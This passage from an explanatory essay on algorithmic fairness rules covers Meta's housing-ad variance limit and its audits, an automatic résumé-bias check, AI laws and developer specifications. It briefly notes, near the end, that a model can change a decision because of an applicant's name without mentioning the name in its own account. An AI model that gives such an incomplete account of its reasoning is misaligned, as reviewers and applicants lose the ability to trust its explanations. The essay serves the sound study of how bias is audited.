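There is less evidence of harm than of confusion. People had downloaded the toolkits more than 600,000 times, but Fairlearn accounted for over half of those downloads, and a download doesn't show how anyone used the software. Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on how the toolkits affected communities. They also note that the four-fifths figure was only a notational convenience in the 2015 paper that turned the rule into a metric.

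### Meta's limit on who sees an advertisement

The most thorough attempt to write an outcome test into the rules for a working AI system concerns housing ads. On 21 June 2022 the US government sued Facebook's owner, Meta, alleging that its algorithms used characteristics such as race and sex to decide who saw these ads. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta settled within a week and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It also agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

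The settlement compares two groups of people. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has recently seen any ad on Meta. The actual audience is everyone who sees this particular ad. For each demographic group, Meta calculates its share of all the ads shown to the eligible audience in the past 30 days, and its share of the times this ad appeared. The variance is

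variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each make up 50% of an ad's eligible audience, but 40% of its showings go to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%. That is the share of showings that would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience.

Meta has to keep only a certain percentage of housing ads below 10% variance, and a smaller percentage below 5%. The Justice Department said these targets would apply in stages. The table gives the figures for ads shown at least 300 times. The first two columns cover January to April 2023 and come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), a report by Guidehouse, the consultancy that checks Meta's compliance. The last column gives the higher targets listed in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

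| Variance | First target | Achieved | Higher target |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sex, 10% or less | 80.6% of ads | 87.6% | 90.2% |
| By sex, 5% or less | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| By estimated race, 10% or less | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% |
| By estimated race, 5% or less | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% |

Meta changes who sees an ad by changing the bids in its auctions. Whenever someone opens Facebook, the ads aimed at that person compete, and each ad's value is

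value = bid × estimated chance that the person will respond + quality score

The system measures the variance while the ad is running and multiplies the bid up or down to bring the delivered shares closer to the eligible ones. The part that chooses whether to raise or lower the bid receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance, but not the viewer's race or sex. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to reduce the variance.

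Guidehouse found that Meta met every target in the first period, and Guidehouse reached the same conclusion in a later report. Its calculations matched Meta's exactly, but they used totals that Meta had supplied. Guidehouse ran no test ads and had no access to Meta's internal data, so it could check the arithmetic much better than the underlying counts.

The measurements are also noisy. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, then adds random noise to protect privacy. When Meta processed the same artificial data 30 times, the variance of one ad ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. On average the noise made Meta's results look worse, reducing the share of artificial ads within the 5% limit from 54% to 33%. Many of those ads were close to the limit, so a little noise could change whether they passed.

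### What the variance limit left out

Imana and colleagues identify three ways to meet the targets without giving more people access to housing ads.

The variance is based on how many times an ad is shown rather than how many people see it, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has equal delivered shares for men and women.

The targets also count every ad equally, however many people see it. If 81% of ads must be within the limit, Meta could meet the target while leaving out the 19% shown most often. Among 32,867 political ads, which the researchers used because Meta publishes data on them, that 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. The terms allow Meta to leave these ads out, but these figures aren't evidence that it does.

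Finally, Meta can equalise access by showing an ad less often to the group that was seeing more of it. The targets don't require Meta to show it more often to the other group.

To test the system from outside, the researchers ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as golf, hair care and college courses. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget, with an audience drawn from North Carolina's voter records and balanced by race and sex.

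The system greatly reduced the variance by race. In all 18 pairs where the researchers measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. Most ads already had a low variance by sex, so there was less to correct.

These figures look better than they should because the researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares and estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that had the system switched on. Those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the system makes delivery more consistent between ads, but weaker evidence that delivery matches the eligible audience.

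With the system switched on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons, the hair-care ad reached fewer people in both demographic groups. The researchers also tested an approach they call budget-splitting, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The loss of reach therefore resulted from how Meta chose to comply, and Meta had no incentive under the targets to choose differently.

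Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where the targets don't apply. The researchers tested this with the hair-care ad on three audiences. Black users received 60–65% of its showings with the system off and 43–44% when it was labelled as a housing ad. They received 55–60% when it was labelled as a job or credit ad, and the variance stayed above 10%. This is only one ad, but it suggests that the binding targets made a difference.

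An outcome rule therefore changed a large AI system in a way that outsiders could detect, which cannot be said of most written principles. Better drafting could fix much of what the rule missed. The researchers recommend counting the people who see an ad instead of the number of times it is shown, setting separate targets for large and small ads, and not letting the total number of showings fall.

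The rule was also easier to apply than it would be in hiring. Nobody has to be qualified to see an advertisement for a flat, so there is no equivalent of the 60 and 40 qualified applicants, and the choice of baseline is less contentious. Meta also controls who sees each ad, while an employer doesn't control who applies. The terms covered only Meta, and the Justice Department said that court oversight would end on 27 June 2026.

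### Automatic verdicts before release

Hiring companies retrain their models often, so developers want checks that run without a person. Yashwant and colleagues describe one for systems that rank résumés by how well they match a job. Language models write neutral résumés and then add details that suggest the applicant's sex, age, origin, languages, disability or distance from work. The software compares the rankings and gives each result one of three verdicts. These are four of its nine measures:

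| Measure | Pass | Investigate | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1 | up to 0.02 | up to 0.05 | above 0.05 |
| Applicants who move on or off the shortlist | up to 5% | up to 10% | above 10% |
| Impact ratio | at least 0.80 | at least 0.70 | below 0.70 |
| Gap in how often qualified applicants make the shortlist | up to 10 points | up to 15 points | above 15 points |

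The software then combines the verdicts into one risk score:

risk = (3 × number of fails + number of "investigate" verdicts) ÷ (3 × total number of results)

The researchers' demonstration used ten versions of each résumé (one neutral and nine with added details) and nine measures, which gave 90 results. None failed and four needed investigation, so the risk score was 1.5%, and a score below 15% counts as low risk. One of the four concerned the neutral résumés, so it indicated imperfect ranking rather than bias.

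The combined score can hide a serious problem because the software ranks applicants only against others with the same added details. Suppose a system deducted 0.10 from the score of every applicant who wasn't in the neutral version. The order within each version wouldn't change, so the shortlists would stay the same and the impact ratio would be 1.0. Only the test of average score change would fail, once for each of the nine versions. If everything else passed, the risk would be 27 ÷ 270, or 10%, which counts as low. In a real applicant pool, where everyone competes together, the same deduction could keep most of those people off the shortlist.

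A company that released every model labelled "low risk" would release this one, though a careful reader would notice the nine failures because the report lists them separately. Yashwant and colleagues also advise against relying on a verdict without the value it is based on.

They require a developer to fix the thresholds before seeing any results, to prevent what they call threshold-shopping. They also warn that a computer may store 0.05 as a number very slightly above 0.05, which could turn a pass into an "investigate" verdict unless the software rounds it first. Their proposal to show executives a second, more relaxed set of thresholds seems less wise, because it would let a score change of 0.04 appear as a pass to the people most likely to read only the colour. They require both sets to appear together with clear labels, but this reduces the danger only if the executives read the labels.

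An automatic check is most useful for detecting changes from the previous version of a model. It is much less useful for deciding whether a model is fair, because the result depends on thresholds and comparisons someone chose.

### What laws and developers ask for instead

AI laws have mostly regulated what companies do about discrimination, not the selection rates their systems produce. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies recruitment software as high-risk. Providers of such software must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and make human oversight possible, but the Act sets no minimum ratio between groups' selection rates. Colorado's original AI Act, also from 2024, required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state passed another statute on automated decisions in 2026.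 California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, allow a company's testing for bias, or its failure to test, as evidence when someone sues.

A duty of care works better for the perfect screener than a fixed ratio does, because the company can explain why its ratio is 0.67. But "reasonable care" isn't specific enough for an engineer to know what to build. A developer who wants something more definite may well use a toolkit and return to the 0.80 threshold.

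The documents that developers write to guide their models also describe conduct. Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should treat people in similar situations similarly, while recognising legitimate differences and not judging purely by outcomes. This is close to the view behind regression, but it doesn't specify which differences are legitimate. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, directs the model not to help a business discriminate illegally against its users. When an employer gives Claude a job applicant's résumé, the applicant is usually not a user, so the document's broader guidance on fairness and harm to others has to cover that case.

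Developers publish the numbers in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In 2025 both companies reported results on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Some of the questions don't contain enough information to answer, and a model does well on those by saying so instead of guessing from a stereotype. The results are useful but weak evidence about hiring, where the model has to make a decision and the employer's prompt can change that decision.

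### Why a model can't follow a ratio

Documents like these describe conduct partly because a model can't follow a rule about selection rates one decision at a time. A model reading a single résumé has no count of the men and women the employer has selected so far. If it had one, the rule would give it a reason to treat the next applicant differently because of sex. Suppose it has accepted 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. To raise the ratio of women's selection rate to men's from 0.75 to 0.80, it would have to apply a lower standard to the next women or a higher one to the next men, and would then fail a paired audit.

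Meta's system does something similar when it adjusts bids in response to a running total. That may be acceptable for deciding how often an ad appears, but an employer who did it with job applicants would be making decisions because of sex.

A developer can still use selection rates to choose between models before any applicants are assessed, and the chosen model then applies the same criteria to everyone. A workable specification therefore needs separate instructions for the model and for the people who build and use it. The model's instruction might be: "Assess each applicant against the listed requirements, and do not let a protected characteristic, or a detail that merely signals one, change the assessment." The developer would have to measure whether the model complies and what effect the requirements have.

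### Combining rules, measurements and explanations

Raghavan and Kim propose much of the developer's half. They would keep comparisons of selection rates and add the accuracy checks described earlier. Firms would have to report accuracy at the cutoff they intend to use or, if recruiters will work down a list, report measures designed for rankings. This would expose a firm that tests a lenient cutoff and then interviews only the top few per cent.

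They would also require firms to document where their data came from, how they defined a good employee and what choices they made in the audit. A firm could look for prejudiced ratings by building the most accurate model it can for each group and comparing the models. If the models differ greatly, similar people may have received different ratings. This is a useful clue, but the models might also differ because the same qualification predicts different things in different groups. Raghavan and Kim say the technique still needs work for complex models.

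The screener with 80% precision would be equal across groups on some of these measures but not others. It finds 80% of the qualified people in each group, but its false-positive rates are 30% and 13%, and the ratio of the groups' selection rates is 0.67. A specification that required equality on every measure would be impossible to meet, but a specification could require firms to report every measure and explain any large gap, provided that it set in advance the few limits that a model must never exceed.

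A reasonable rule would require a model to pass the paired audit and require its developer to explain gaps in selection rates and error rates. A developer can control whether a name changes the model's answer, and no difference in qualifications can excuse a real effect. The developer has less control over selection rates, and gaps in them may have a good explanation. People who think unequal outcomes are wrong in themselves will find this rule too weak. The Office of Legal Counsel, which treats disparities mainly as evidence of intent, would probably find the duty to explain too strong.

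The table tests this combination against failures that defeat one or more of the tests when used alone.

| Failure | What should catch it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The employer assesses men carefully and picks women by lottery | Accuracy for each group | The performance records may be poor |
| Supervisors underrate one group | Selection rates, followed by an explanation | The explanation may rely on the same ratings |
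| A requirement is harder than the job, like Dial's strength test | Selection rates, followed by an explanation | Nobody may check the explanation |
| Chance pushes a fair system over a limit | Confidence intervals and a margin fixed in advance | Small employers will rarely have enough data |
| The developer picks favourable test data | Selection rates among real applicants | Some people lose out before anyone notices |
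| The model behaves differently in the employer's software | Paired audits of the whole system, repeated after changes | Outsiders may not have access |
| A perfect screener has a ratio of 0.67 | An explanation based on qualifications | Someone has to decide who counts as qualified |

The combination does better than any single test, but it depends heavily on the explanation. A company can nearly always think of a reason for a gap. Dial had two for its strength test, and it took expert witnesses to show that neither was good enough. So an explanation should include evidence that someone else can check, such as a study of whether each requirement predicts good work. It should also list the other models the developer tried, with their accuracy and selection rates.

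The model's own account of its decisions is a poor substitute, since a model can change its answer because of a name without mentioning the name. Barach's software tests decisions more directly. It rescores each person after setting characteristics such as race, sex and age to those of the advantaged group, and flags decisions that change. In census data where a "favourable decision" meant predicting a high income, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the software ranked highest found 55% of the people harmed, while choosing cases by group found 6%. The comparison somewhat favours the software, because Barach defines harm by the same substitution that the software performs, but the software would still help a reviewer with limited time.

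Correcting the flagged decisions raised the ratio of favourable decisions substantially, but not to four-fifths. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features labelled as merit, such as education and working hours, which are correlated with group membership. The software can identify decisions that depend directly on a protected characteristic, but the developer must still justify using education and working hours.
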